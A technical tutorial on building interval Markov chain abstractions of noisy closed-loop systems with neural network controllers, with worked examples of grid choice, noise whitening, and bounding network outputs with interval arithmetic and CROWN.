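# Interval Markov chain abstractions of neural control loops built with bound propagation

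## The closed loop, the probability being bounded and the finite model

An interval Markov chain abstraction is a finite probabilistic model that stands in for a system with continuous states and random noise in its motion. A computer can use the finite model to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that the original system stays inside a safe region for a set number of steps, or that it reaches a goal. The technique comes from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems instead of testing samples of their behaviour. If a neural network controls the system, building the abstraction also requires bounds on the network's output over whole sets of inputs, which bound propagation computes.

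*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) studies networks loosely inspired by ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems. Verification tools could already prove that every input in some box leads to an output in some range. Such a proof does not cover the closed loop, in which the network's output moves the aircraft and the aircraft's new position becomes the network's next input. Reachability analysis does cover the loop, but many versions of it ignore noise, and those that include it only mark states as reachable or unreachable. A system then fails the analysis even if its chance of reaching an unsafe state is minute. Under Gaussian noise, which can push the state any distance with some small probability, every system would fail. The quantity to bound is therefore the probability that the system leaves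 the safe set within N steps.

### The closed loop and its transition kernel

Write x for the present state, a vector of n real numbers such as positions and speeds, and x' for the state one step later. The closed loop, meaning the system together with its controller, obeys

x' = f(x) + v.

The vector v is additive noise, drawn independently at each step. Its distribution is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ unless stated otherwise. The function f is deterministic. If g denotes the equations of motion and π the controller network, then f(x) = g(x, π(x)). When good equations of motion are unavailable, a neural network dynamic model (NNDM), a network trained to predict the next state, can replace them. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, point out that an NNDM and a neural controller can be joined into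 a single network, which then serves as f. Because the controller is fixed, there are no actions left to choose, and f depends on the state alone.

The transition kernel T(X | x) is the probability that the next state lies in the set X when the present state is x. For Gaussian noise it is the mass that a bell curve centred at f(x) places on X:

T(X | x) = ∫ N(y | f(x), Σ) dy, with the integral over all y in X.

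In one dimension, with standard deviation σ and X = [a, b], this becomes

T([a, b] | x) = Φ((b − f(x))/σ) − Φ((a − f(x))/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The controller enters this formula only through f(x), the centre of the curve. Anyone who can enclose f(x) for all x in some set can therefore also bound the kernel for all x in that set, and the whole method rests on this.

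### Safety and reach-avoid

Let S be the safe set and x(0), x(1), …, x(N) the states that the loop visits. The safety probability from a starting state x is the probability that all of these states lie in S, given x(0) = x. For a set of starting states, *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) uses the smallest safety probability of any state in the set. One minus the safety probability is the probability that the loop visits a state outside S within N steps, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other. The horizon N has to be finite because additive Gaussian noise eventually drives the state out of any bounded set, which makes the safety probability over an infinite horizon zero.

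A reach-avoid probability adds a goal set G. The loop succeeds if some x(i) with i ≤ N lies in G and every earlier state lies in S, regardless of what happens after it reaches G. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) states the same condition in temporal logic, a formal language for properties of behaviour over time, where it is called "bounded until".

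On paper the safety probability follows from a short recursion. Let p(x, k) be the probability of staying in S for the next k steps, with p(x, 0) equal to 1 inside S and 0 outside. Then, for x in S,

p(x, k+1) = ∫ p(y, k) T(dy | x), with the integral over all y in S.

Each step of the recursion needs a separate integral for every x in S, and S is uncountable. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the exact value is generally infeasible to compute, even for linear systems.

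### The running example

A system with one state variable and a network of two neurons is enough to carry every step of the method in numbers:

x' = x + u + v, with u = −ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, the most common building block of neural networks. The noise v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The region under study is S = [−1.5, 1.5], cut into three cells:

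- A = [−1.5, −0.5]
- B = [−0.5, 0.5]
- C = [0.5, 1.5]

For positive x the network returns u = −x, so without noise the next state is 0. For negative x it returns u = −0.5x, so without noise the next state is 0.5x. From any x between 0 and 1.5 the loop stays in the region for one step with probability Φ(3) − Φ(−3) = 0.997. From x = −1.5 the bell curve is centred at −0.75, so the probability falls to Φ(4.5) − Φ(−1.5) = 0.933.

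### What simulation gives, and what a bound gives

If 9,900 of 10,000 simulated runs of this loop from x = 1 stay safe, the estimated probability of staying safe from that state is 0.99, with a standard error of about 0.001. This is a good estimate for x = 1, but it provides statistical confidence, not certainty. It gives little information about x = −1.5, where the controller is weaker, and no finite number of such batches covers every starting state. Katz and colleagues note more generally that good performance in random trials does not guarantee safe actions in all scenarios. The continuum of starting states is the main obstacle, even when the noise has only finitely many outcomes. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats that case. One starting state there leads to an ordinary finite Markov chain, which a computer can solve, but the full model has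 continuous states and still needs an abstraction.

An abstraction gives each cell a lower and an upper bound, and Adams and colleagues prove for their construction that the true probability lies between them for every starting state in the cell. The bounds can be far apart. Laurenti and Lahijanian consider the loop x' = x + v with noise of standard deviation 0.1, safe set [−1, 1], ten steps, and starting states anywhere in [−0.25, 0.25]. The true safety probability is 0.9884. An abstraction with cells 0.1 wide gives a lower bound of only about 0.75, and one with cells 0.02 wide gives 0.975. The main alternative is to find a stochastic barrier function, a non-negative function that is at least 1 outside the safe set and whose expected growth per step limits the probability of leaving it. On the same simple loop, the best polynomial barrier in their comparison gives a lower bound of 0.8386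 and a neural-network barrier gives 0.802, both well below the true probability. Barriers often take less computation, however, because they need no grid when the dynamics are linear or polynomial.

### From a Markov chain to an interval Markov chain

A Markov chain is a finite set of states with one number P(q, q') for each pair, the probability of moving from q to q'. Each row sums to 1, and the next state depends only on the present one. A cell can serve as a state of such a chain only if all its points have the same probability of moving to each cell. In the running example, cell C meets this condition, since every point of C has 0 as its noise-free successor and reaches B with probability 0.683. Cell A does not, since the loop enters B with probability 0.625 from x = −0.5 and 0.302 from x = −1.5.

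An interval Markov chain (IMC) keeps the whole range. It has a finite set of states and two functions, P_low(q, q') and P_up(q, q'), which bound each transition probability from below and above. In each row the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that at least one proper distribution fits. Dutreix and Coogan (2018), in *Efficient Verification for Stochastic Mixed Monotone Systems*, call an IMC an abstraction of a system when, for every pair of cells,

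P_low(q, q') ≤ min T(q' | x) and P_up(q, q') ≥ max T(q' | x),

with minimum and maximum over all x in q. If both hold with equality, the abstraction is tight. They also observe that the intervals [0, 1] everywhere meet the definition for any system. Such an abstraction is sound, meaning that its bounds contain the true probability, and it is useless. Nearly all the work in this field goes into narrower intervals.

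One extra state, the sink, represents all states outside the region. It is absorbing, so the chain stays in it with probability 1 after entering. Any run that leaves the region therefore counts as a failure, even if the real system would have come back.

The distributions that fit a row's intervals form the ambiguity set of that state, and an adversary is a function that picks one of them at each step, given the path so far. Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015), in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, give an example with four states. From q0 the chain moves to q1 with probability in [0.58, 0.61] or to q2 with probability in [0.39, 0.41]. From q1 it moves to q2 with probability in [0.15, 0.20], and the remaining probability is for staying at q1 or moving to q3. An adversary that picks 0.60 for the first move and 0.20 for the second gives the path q0,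 q1, q2 a probability of 0.12. Over all adversaries, the probability of this path ranges from 0.0885 to 0.122. The lower end uses 0.59 for the first move because each row must add up to 1, and 0.58 would leave 0.42 for q2, more than its interval allows. The interval for q1 can therefore be narrowed to [0.59, 0.61] without removing any distribution from the ambiguity set.

An IMC can be read as a family of ordinary Markov chains, one unknown member of which is the true chain, or as a process in which an adversary may choose a new distribution at every visit to a state. Abstractions need the second reading because the loop may pass through cell A once near −0.5 and later near −1.5, with quite different probabilities of entering B, and a fixed chain could not represent both visits. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) uses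 this reading for the same reason. The true distribution over cells is always one of the adversary's options, so the worst adversary gives a valid lower bound on the probability of safety and the best one gives a valid upper bound.

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) is an IMC with a choice of actions in each state and a separate row of intervals for each action. A strategy picks the action, and then the adversary picks the distribution. The loop in the running example is fixed, so each state has a single action and an IMC is enough. An IMDP is useful when an engineer wants to choose among several controllers, or when a network selects from a short list of commands and selects different ones at different points of the same cell.

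### Where the method comes from

Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the IMDP under that name, as a set of ordinary decision processes whose transition probabilities and rewards lie within given bounds. One use they proposed was to group many states into one and use the intervals to represent the differences between them, which is how a cell works. Later work usually cites the journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000). Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended the model to probabilities of reaching a set. Early work on continuous systems picked one representative point per cell, built an ordinary Markov chain from these points and bounded the error separately. That error generally grows in proportion to the number of steps. For systems with bounded noise, Lahijanian and colleagues instead included the variation inside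 each cell in the intervals. They sorted the cells into those that definitely, possibly and never satisfy a requirement, and split the cells responsible for the largest gaps.

The search for the minimum and maximum over each cell took the most computation. Dutreix and Coogan avoided most of this work for mixed monotone systems, whose update can be written as a function of two copies of the state that increases in one and decreases in the other. Evaluating that function at two combinations of a rectangular cell's corners gives bounds on all noise-free next states, in any dimension. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build IMDPs efficiently for systems with linear dynamics.

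Neural controllers fit neither class in general. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a constraint solver to handle a linear system with a ReLU controller and Gaussian noise. For each pair of cells, the solver checks whether any state in one can reach the other with probability q or more. If none can, q is an upper bound on the transition probability. Adams and colleagues replaced the solver with linear bounds on the network, which let them handle a five-dimensional system whose networks have five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Their final model had about 15,000 states and took roughly two hours on a laptop processor.

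Later research has mostly changed the finite model. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2025) splits the intervals by coordinate. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) shows that IMDPs built from enclosures of the next states do not always converge to the true probability as the grid gets finer.

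### The procedure in brief

The method divides a region into a grid of cells. Each cell becomes a state of the IMC, which also has a sink state. For each cell, a bound propagation method such as CROWN computes linear functions that bound the network from below and above over the whole cell. Combining these functions with the rest of f gives an enclosure of the cell's post image, the set of its noise-free next states. The Gaussian's mean can lie anywhere in that enclosure, and the positions that minimise and maximise the probability of moving from one cell to another give the interval for that pair. Robust value iteration then computes lower and upper bounds on the probability over N steps, under the worst and best adversaries respectively. If the required probability lies between a cell's two bounds, the cell remains undecided. The procedure then splits some cells and runs again.

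## Choosing the region, the grid and the noise coordinates

Before bounding the network, anyone building an interval Markov chain has to choose how much of the state space to cover, where to put the cell boundaries and along which axes to cut. These choices take little computation, but a poor one can leave the final bounds too wide to be useful, even if the network were known exactly.

### The region and the sink

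The cells cover a bounded region and the sink represents everything outside it, so under Gaussian noise the loop can enter the sink from every cell. In the running example, the region S ends three standard deviations from 0. The loop therefore leaves S with probability 0.0027 per step from cell C, and with at least that probability from every other state in S. Over ten steps, the probability of leaving is at least about 0.027, however fine the grid is.

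In a pure safety problem, the safe set is the region. If the safe set is not a box, the builder can enclose it in one and treat the extra cells as obstacles. A reach-avoid problem may have no natural outer edge, as when a car has to reach a parking space without hitting anything. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes "stay inside a bounded set" part of the requirement. If the original requirement has no such clause, the lower bound still holds, since a run that succeeds without leaving the region also succeeds in the original problem. The upper bound can fail, because a real run may leave the region, come back and reach the goal. Counting the sink as a success when computing the upper bound fixes this. Moving the edge from three to four standard deviations away from the typical next state cuts the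 chance of leaving from 0.0027 to 0.00006 per step, but requires more cells.

The interval for the sink comes from the region as a whole:

P_low(q, sink) = 1 − max T(S | x) and P_up(q, sink) = 1 − min T(S | x),

with maximum and minimum over all x in q. Cauchi and colleagues and Skovbekk and colleagues both use this form. The version that Adams and colleagues print has the sink where S should be, a slip that would give cell C a probability of 0.997 of leaving.

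For cell A, the noise-free next states run from −0.75 to −0.25. The loop stays in S with probability between 0.933 and 0.994, so the sink interval is [0.006, 0.067]. Summing the minimum probabilities for each cell gives a much looser upper bound, because no single state in A attains all the minima. The minima for moving from A to A, B and C are 0.302, 0.302 and 0.006, which leave up to 0.389 for the sink.

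An ordinary interval Markov chain needs only one sink, but the models of Mathiesen and colleagues, which store separate intervals for each coordinate, need one sink per coordinate. Reaching any of these sinks counts as failure.

### Lining up the cells with goals and obstacles

The finite model checks a requirement from the cells that a run visits, so each cell must be labelled as goal, obstacle or neither. Adams and colleagues assume that every region of interest is an exact union of cells, so any point in a cell determines the cell's label. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) makes the same assumption and treats it as harmless. The assumption is harmless when goals and obstacles are boxes parallel to the axes, because a grid line can run along every edge, but it fails for a round obstacle or a slanted wall.

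Suppose the loop in the running example should reach the goal G = [−0.25, 0.25] in one step. From any point of C, the next state falls in G with probability 0.383 and in the larger cell B = [−0.5, 0.5] with probability 0.683. Labelling each cell by its centre makes B a goal cell and gives a lower bound of 0.683, which is higher than the true probability. If B is not labelled as a goal cell, the lower bound is 0, which is correct but uninformative. Using that same label for the upper bound makes it 0 as well, which is below the true probability. The transition probabilities from C are exact here, so the whole error comes from the labels. Adding grid lines at −0.25 and 0.25 removes it.

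For cells that straddle a boundary, the safe procedure is to label the grid twice:

| | A cell counts as goal if it | A cell counts as obstacle if it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | lies wholly inside the goal | touches an obstacle |
| Upper bound | touches the goal | lies wholly inside an obstacle |

A cell that touches both a goal and an obstacle counts as an obstacle for the lower bound and as a goal for the upper bound. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, build the lower-bound labelling into their definition of a "conservative partition". The safe cells must lie inside the safe set, the goal cells must lie inside the goal, and the avoid state must contain all of the unsafe set and may contain more. Cauchi and colleagues prove that the lower bound holds for any grid labelled this way, and that the upper bound needs the other labelling and a second run of the computation.

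In the convergence tests of Mathiesen and colleagues, the gap between the bounds shrinks as the grid gets finer, but on a car parking problem it rises slightly at some of the finer grids, which they attribute to misaligned cells. The region there is [−10, 10] on both axes. The car should reach [4, 10] × [−4, 0] and avoid [4, 10] × [0, 4], so the edges that matter lie at −4, 0 and 4. A uniform grid has lines at all three only if the number of slices per axis is a multiple of 10. A grid with 40 slices is therefore aligned, but with 45 the cells are narrower and a row of them straddles each edge. The goal has an area of 24, while the cells wholly inside it cover only 20.5 and the cells that touch it cover 27.7. Misalignment at 0 does the most harm because the goal and the obstacle share that edge, so every cell along it counts as an obstacle in one run and a goal in the other.

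On aligned grids, the mean gap on the same benchmark shrinks roughly in proportion to the cell width. With 50, 100, 150, 300 and 600 slices per axis, all multiples of 10, the gap at 100 steps is 0.0204, 0.0107, 0.0070, 0.0028 and 0.0014. Using 40 slices instead of 45 takes no extra computation, so alignment should take priority over a finer grid.

### Coordinates in which the noise is independent

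If the noise in each coordinate is independent of the others, with standard deviations σ₁, …, σₙ, the probability of landing in a box is a product of one-dimensional terms:

T([a₁, b₁] × … × [aₙ, bₙ] | x) = ∏ᵢ [Φ((bᵢ − fᵢ(x))/σᵢ) − Φ((aᵢ − fᵢ(x))/σᵢ)].

Correlated noise breaks this formula. Take the covariance matrix

Σ = [[0.10, 0.05], [0.05, 0.05]],

which arises in a two-dimensional example of Cauchi and colleagues. The variances are 0.10 and 0.05, and the correlation is 0.71. If the noise-free next state is the origin, the probability that both coordinates end up positive is 0.375. Multiplying the two separate probabilities gives 0.25.

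The cure is a change of coordinates, z = Wx, with a matrix W that satisfies WΣWᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this whitening. The standard choice is the inverse square root W = Σ^(−1/2), the Mahalanobis transformation. Here it comes out in whole numbers:

W = [[4, −2], [−2, 6]], so z₁ = 4x₁ − 2x₂ and z₂ = −2x₁ + 6x₂.

The noise in z₁ has variance 16 × 0.10 − 16 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.05 = 1. The same calculation gives 1 for z₂, and the covariance between the two is 0. For Gaussian noise, zero covariance means independence, so the product formula holds again, with every σᵢ equal to 1 and Wf(x) in place of f(x).

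The builder must then lay the grid in the transformed space, so that the cells are boxes in z. The unit box with z₁ and z₂ both between 0 and 1 is a slanted parallelogram in the original coordinates, with corners (0, 0), (0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3). If the noise-free next state is (0.2, 0.15), it maps to z = (0.5, 0.5), the centre of the box. With noise, the next state lands in this cell with probability 0.383 × 0.383 = 0.147, which we can compute without a two-dimensional integral. In the new coordinates, the loop is z' = Wf(W⁻¹z) plus standard normal noise. Adams and colleagues therefore bound the network together with W and W⁻¹, over boxes in z.

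Whitening can undo the alignment of the previous step. In the example from Cauchi and colleagues, W turns the square region [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] into a parallelogram with corners (4, 8), (12, −16), (−4, −8) and (−12, 16), which no set of boxes fills exactly. They use two grids, one inside the region and one that covers it, to get lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the sink. The goal and obstacle become slanted too, so in that mode of the system Cauchi and colleagues shrink the goal and enlarge the obstacle to whole cells, as the rule for the lower bound requires, and use smaller cells near both.

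The choice of W leaves some room to limit this damage. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that any rotation of a whitening matrix is again a whitening matrix, so infinitely many exist. The inverse square root keeps the new coordinates as close as possible to the old ones. Cauchi and colleagues and Adams and colleagues use a version that first rotates the state onto the eigenvectors of Σ and then rescales it; Adams and colleagues also call theirs the Mahalanobis transformation. A third version, from the Cholesky factorisation, is triangular. For the Σ above it gives

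z₁ = 4.47(x₁ − x₂) and z₂ = 4.47x₂.

A wall at a fixed value of x₂ is then also at a fixed value of z₂, so a corridor bounded in x₂ stays aligned with the axes. Reversing the variable order keeps walls at fixed x₁ aligned instead. If Σ is already diagonal, whitening only rescales the axes, so boxes stay axis-aligned.

Independence matters even more for models that store separate intervals for each coordinate. Mathiesen and colleagues state that their framework does not apply if the noise is dependent across coordinates, and *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), which builds similar models from observed transitions, still assumes independence. Whitening makes the coordinates independent when the noise is additive and Gaussian with a known, constant covariance. For other distributions, whitened coordinates can still depend on each other, so whitening does not guarantee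 that the probability factorises.

### Cell width against the noise

The width of a transition interval depends on how far apart the noise-free successors of a cell's points lie, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Consider a loop in one dimension that sends the cell [0, w] onto [0, sw], where s is the factor by which the loop stretches the cell. The table gives the interval for the probability of landing back in [0, w]:

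| Cell width w | No stretch (s = 1) | Stretch s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | [0.079, 0.080] | [0.076, 0.080] |
| 1σ | [0.341, 0.383] | [0.136, 0.383] |
| 2σ | [0.477, 0.683] | [0.023, 0.683] |
| 5σ | [0.500, 0.988] | [0.000, 0.988] |
| 10σ | [0.500, 1.000] | [0.000, 1.000] |

The last row shows how an interval becomes uninformative. When the cell is ten standard deviations wide, a successor in the middle of the target almost certainly stays there despite the noise, which pushes the upper bound to 1. With s = 2, another successor lies at 2w, ten standard deviations beyond the target, which pushes the lower bound to 0. An adversary that can choose any probability in [0, 1] at every step can usually drive the final lower bound to 0 as well.

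In one dimension, moving the centre of a bell curve with standard deviation σ by a distance d changes the probability of any fixed interval by at most 0.4d/σ. The transition interval is therefore never wider than 0.4 times the width of the post image divided by σ. A post image no wider than a quarter of a standard deviation keeps the transition interval's width below 0.1. In the running example, cell A has width 1 and the loop halves it, so the post image has width 0.5, equal to σ. The bound is then 0.4, and the actual interval for moving from A to B, [0.302, 0.625], is 0.32 wide.

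A loop with little noise is easier to predict than a noisy one but harder to abstract, because it needs narrower cells. If the noise is negligible, reachability analysis that ignores it may be the better tool.

With several state variables, the coordinate with the widest post image relative to its noise tends to dominate the error. Cauchi and colleagues bound the probability that a linear system stays in [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] for two steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.15 in one coordinate and 0.05 in the other. With 19 slices per axis, the cells are 0.7 standard deviations wide in the first coordinate and 2.1 in the second, and the largest gap between the bounds is 0.211. With 61 slices per axis, the gap falls to 0.068, again nearly in proportion to the cell width. An 11 by 33 grid has about as many cells as a 19 by 19 grid, but its cells are 1.2 standard deviations wide in both coordinates.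 This suits the system better because its dynamics shrink both coordinates by similar factors.

A neural network model of a cart balancing a pole shows the problem with cells much wider than the noise. Mathiesen and colleagues divide each of its two velocity ranges, from −34 to 34, into 20 slices. Each slice is 3.4 wide, more than ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.32. Even with 192,000 cells, the mean lower bound on the probability of staying safe for ten steps is 0.004, and the mean gap to the upper bound is 0.763. The system may be hard to keep safe in any case, but cells this wide could hardly have shown that.

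How much f stretches a cell depends on the controller, and a steep network can stretch one part of the region far more than another. Evaluating f at the corners of a few cells gives a rough estimate of the stretch, which is enough to choose a sensible first cell width. Cells can differ in width, and splitting only those that leave the answer undecided usually takes less computation than refining the whole grid.

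## Bounding the neural network's output on each cell

A sound abstraction needs an enclosure of f(x) that holds at every point of the cell. Evaluating f at a few corners doesn't guarantee this, though it is good enough for choosing a cell width. Finding the exact range of a ReLU network over a box is NP-hard, so the usual approach is to compute a guaranteed enclosure that may be wider than the exact range. Bound propagation does this layer by layer. Any excess width passes into the transition intervals and then into the final probabilities.

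In the running example, write p = ReLU(x) and m = ReLU(−x) for the outputs of the two neurons. The control is u = −p + 0.5m, and the noise-free next state is

f(x) = x − p + 0.5m.

On cell B = [−0.5, 0.5], the next-state mean is 0 for positive x and 0.5x for negative x. Its true range is therefore [−0.25, 0], the standard for judging every method below.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest form of bound propagation replaces each value the network computes with a range. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give the rules in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. If the input h of a linear layer Wh + b has a range with centre c and half-width δ, the output range has centre Wc + b and half-width |W|δ, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing activation function such as ReLU or tanh, applying the function to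 the ends of the input range gives the ends of the output range. This takes about as long as running the network twice.

For cell B the calculation goes as follows:

- x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and so does −x.
- p and m each lie in [0, 0.5].
- −p lies in [−0.5, 0] and 0.5m in [0, 0.25], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.25].
- x + u lies in [−1, 0.75].

The range for u is exact, since the controller returns 0.25 at x = −0.5 and −0.5 at x = 0.5. All of the error comes from the last line. A next state of −1 would need both x = −0.5 and u = −0.5, but the controller returns −0.5 only at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence between x and u, so the enclosure is seven times as wide as the true range.

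Cell C = [0.5, 1.5], where every noise-free successor is 0, is an even clearer case. Interval arithmetic puts u in [−1.5, −0.5] and x + u in [−1, 1], an interval four noise standard deviations wide. A better method for bounding u could not help, because the range of u is already exact here too. Narrower cells help, but slowly, because on a piece of width w to the right of 0, interval arithmetic returns [−w, w] although the true value is always 0.

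The same loss occurs inside a network whenever two neurons depend on the same input. Gowal and colleagues avoid a little of this loss by merging the last linear layer with the linear quantity they want to bound. For example, suppose a controller's two outputs both equal the same neuron, whose range is [0, 1], and the dynamics use their difference. Bounding the outputs separately gives the interval [−1, 1] for the difference, while multiplying out the weights first gives exactly 0.

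Gowal and colleagues also found that a network can be trained so that interval arithmetic bounds its output more tightly. On handwritten digits with pixel perturbations of up to 0.3, their training lowered the verified error rate from 19.32 to 8.05 per cent. Such training would tighten the range of u, which is already tight in the running example, but it would not help capture the dependence between u and x.

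### Linear bounds on a single neuron

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each neuron by two linear functions of its input instead of two numbers. These functions keep the input as a variable, so terms that depend on the same state can cancel later.

Let y be the input of a ReLU neuron and [l, r] a range that contains y for every state in the cell. If l ≥ 0, the neuron returns y itself, and if r ≤ 0, it returns 0. The neuron is linear over the whole cell in both cases and needs no approximation. Verifiers call such a neuron stable. If l < 0 < r, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN uses

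αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ r(y − l)/(r − l), with any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (r, r). ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this chord. The lower line passes through the origin. For positive y it lies below y because α is at most 1, and for negative y it lies below 0 because α is at least 0. Both neurons of the running example have the input range [−0.5, 0.5] on cell B, which gives

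αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ 0.5y + 0.25.

The upper line is furthest from the truth at y = 0, where it is 0.25 too high.

Functions such as tanh and the sigmoid are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so their linear bounds depend on where the input range lies. If the curve is concave on the whole range, the chord between the endpoints is a valid lower bound and any tangent is a valid upper bound. If it is convex on the whole range, the chord is the upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. If the range contains 0, the upper bound is a line through the left endpoint that touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0, and the lower bound is a line through the right endpoint that touches it at some d ≤ 0. If the point of contact would fall outside the range, the chord replaces that line.

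Zhang and colleagues find d by binary search. A tangent slightly to the right of the exact d still gives a valid upper bound, whereas one slightly to the left may cut through the curve near the left endpoint, so the search has to stop on the correct side. For tanh on [−1, 1], the point of contact is d = 0.458 and the bounds are

0.816y − 0.055 ≤ tanh(y) ≤ 0.816y + 0.055.

The two lines are 0.11 apart everywhere, while the range that interval arithmetic would pass on, [−0.76, 0.76], is 1.52 wide.

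### Substituting backwards to the state

CROWN combines the bounds on single neurons into bounds on the output, starting from the output and working back to the state. Write a network as y_k = W_k h_{k−1} + b_k and h_k = ReLU(y_k), with h_0 = x. Let F be the quantity to bound, expressed as a linear function of the last hidden layer. An upper bound on F takes three steps:

1. Check the sign of each neuron's coefficient in F. Replace the neuron's output with its upper line if the coefficient is positive and with its lower line if it is negative.
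2. The result is a linear function of y_k. Substitute W_k h_{k−1} + b_k for y_k and collect the terms.
3. Repeat for the layer before, until only x is left.

The lower bound uses the opposite lines. Every replacement is an inequality that holds throughout the cell, so the end result does too:

A_L x + b_L ≤ F(x) ≤ A_U x + b_U, for all x in the cell.

A neuron may affect the output along many paths. Collecting the terms in step 2 adds up these effects before any bounding, so contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

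A linear function on a box takes its largest and smallest values at corners. For a cell with centre c and half-widths δ, the formulas are

max F ≤ A_U c + |A_U|δ + b_U and min F ≥ A_L c − |A_L|δ + b_L.

The substitution works for any quantity that depends linearly on the neurons and the state, including f(x) = x − p + 0.5m. In the upper bound on cell B, p has a negative coefficient and gets its lower line α_p x, and m has a positive coefficient and gets its upper line, −0.5x + 0.25. This gives

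f(x) ≤ x − α_p x + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.25) = (0.75 − α_p)x + 0.125.

The lower bound uses p ≤ 0.5x + 0.25 and m ≥ −α_m x:

f(x) ≥ x − 0.5x − 0.25 − 0.5α_m x = 0.5(1 − α_m)x − 0.25.

When both lower slopes are 0, the upper function 0.75x + 0.125 has a maximum of 0.5 at the right end of the cell, and the lower function 0.5x − 0.25 has a minimum of −0.5 at the left end, so the enclosure is [−0.5, 0.5]. When both slopes are 1, the upper function −0.25x + 0.125 has a maximum of 0.25 at the left end, and the lower function is the constant −0.25, so the enclosure shrinks to [−0.25, 0.25].

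These functions are valid only inside the cell for which CROWN computed them. At x = 1 the function −0.25x + 0.125 gives −0.125, which is below the true value of 0. CROWN therefore has to run separately on every cell of the grid. On cells A and C no neuron changes sign, so CROWN returns f exactly. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.25, 0.25] for A, which is three times as wide as the true range.

In a network with several hidden layers, the line for a neuron in the third layer depends on its input range [l, r], which is not known in advance. CROWN computes this range by treating the neuron's input as F and applying the same substitution to the earlier layers. Every layer needs its own backward pass, so for a network with K layers of n neurons each, the total number of operations grows as K²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor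 core. Controllers usually have only a few hundred neurons, but the bounds may have to be computed for many thousands of grid cells.

### Choosing the lower slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 is valid, but the choice can halve the width of the enclosure, as in cell B. The older Fast-Lin method gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which is 0.5 here and leads to [−0.375, 0.25]. Zhang and colleagues instead take α = 1 if r ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. Their rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which equals (1 − α)r²/2 + αl²/2. This is linear in α, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. On large networks, the rule let them certify image perturbations 19 to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin could.

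The area is only a proxy, because it doesn't account for what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. On cell B, for example, the upper bound is 0.125 + 0.5|0.75 − α_p|, which is smallest at α_p = 0.75, a slope that the area rule would never pick. Choosing this slope lowers the upper bound from 0.25 to 0.125. The best lower slope for the other neuron is α_m = 1, which leaves the lower bound at −0.25.

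Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, find such slopes automatically, using a method now known as alpha-CROWN. The bounds are differentiable functions of the slopes, so a gradient method can adjust all the slopes together, moving any that leaves [0, 1] back to the nearest end. For the lower bound, the method maximises over α the minimum over x of the linear lower function. For the upper bound, it minimises over α the maximum over x of the linear upper function. Their printed formula has the optimisation over α the wrong way round, which would select the loosest slopes.

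An alternative is a linear program, which uses both lower lines of every ReLU, y and 0, as constraints at once. If the neurons' input ranges stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. On cell B both give 0.125. But alpha-CROWN also adjusts the slopes that determine those input ranges, which a linear program cannot do because the problem would no longer be linear. In deeper networks alpha-CROWN's bound can therefore be tighter than the linear program's, and Xu and colleagues report that alpha-CROWN takes one or two orders of magnitude less time.

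No choice of the slope α_p can remove the last 0.125 from the upper bound. The upper function (0.75 − α_p)x + 0.125 always equals 0.125 at x = 0, because the chord above the ReLU of neuron m is 0.25 too high there.

### Removing the remaining error by splitting

An unstable neuron causes error only because its output bends inside the cell. If the bound computation cuts cell B at 0, both neurons are stable on each half. On [−0.5, 0], p is 0 and m is −x, so f(x) = 0.5x and the range is [−0.25, 0]. On [0, 0.5], the two terms in x cancel, so f(x) = 0 and the union of the two ranges is the true range on B.

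| Method on cell B | Enclosure of the next-state mean | Width in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−1, 0.75] | 3.5 |
| CROWN, lower slopes 0 | [−0.5, 0.5] | 2 |
| CROWN, lower slopes 1 | [−0.25, 0.25] | 1 |
| CROWN, optimised slopes | [−0.25, 0.125] | 0.75 |
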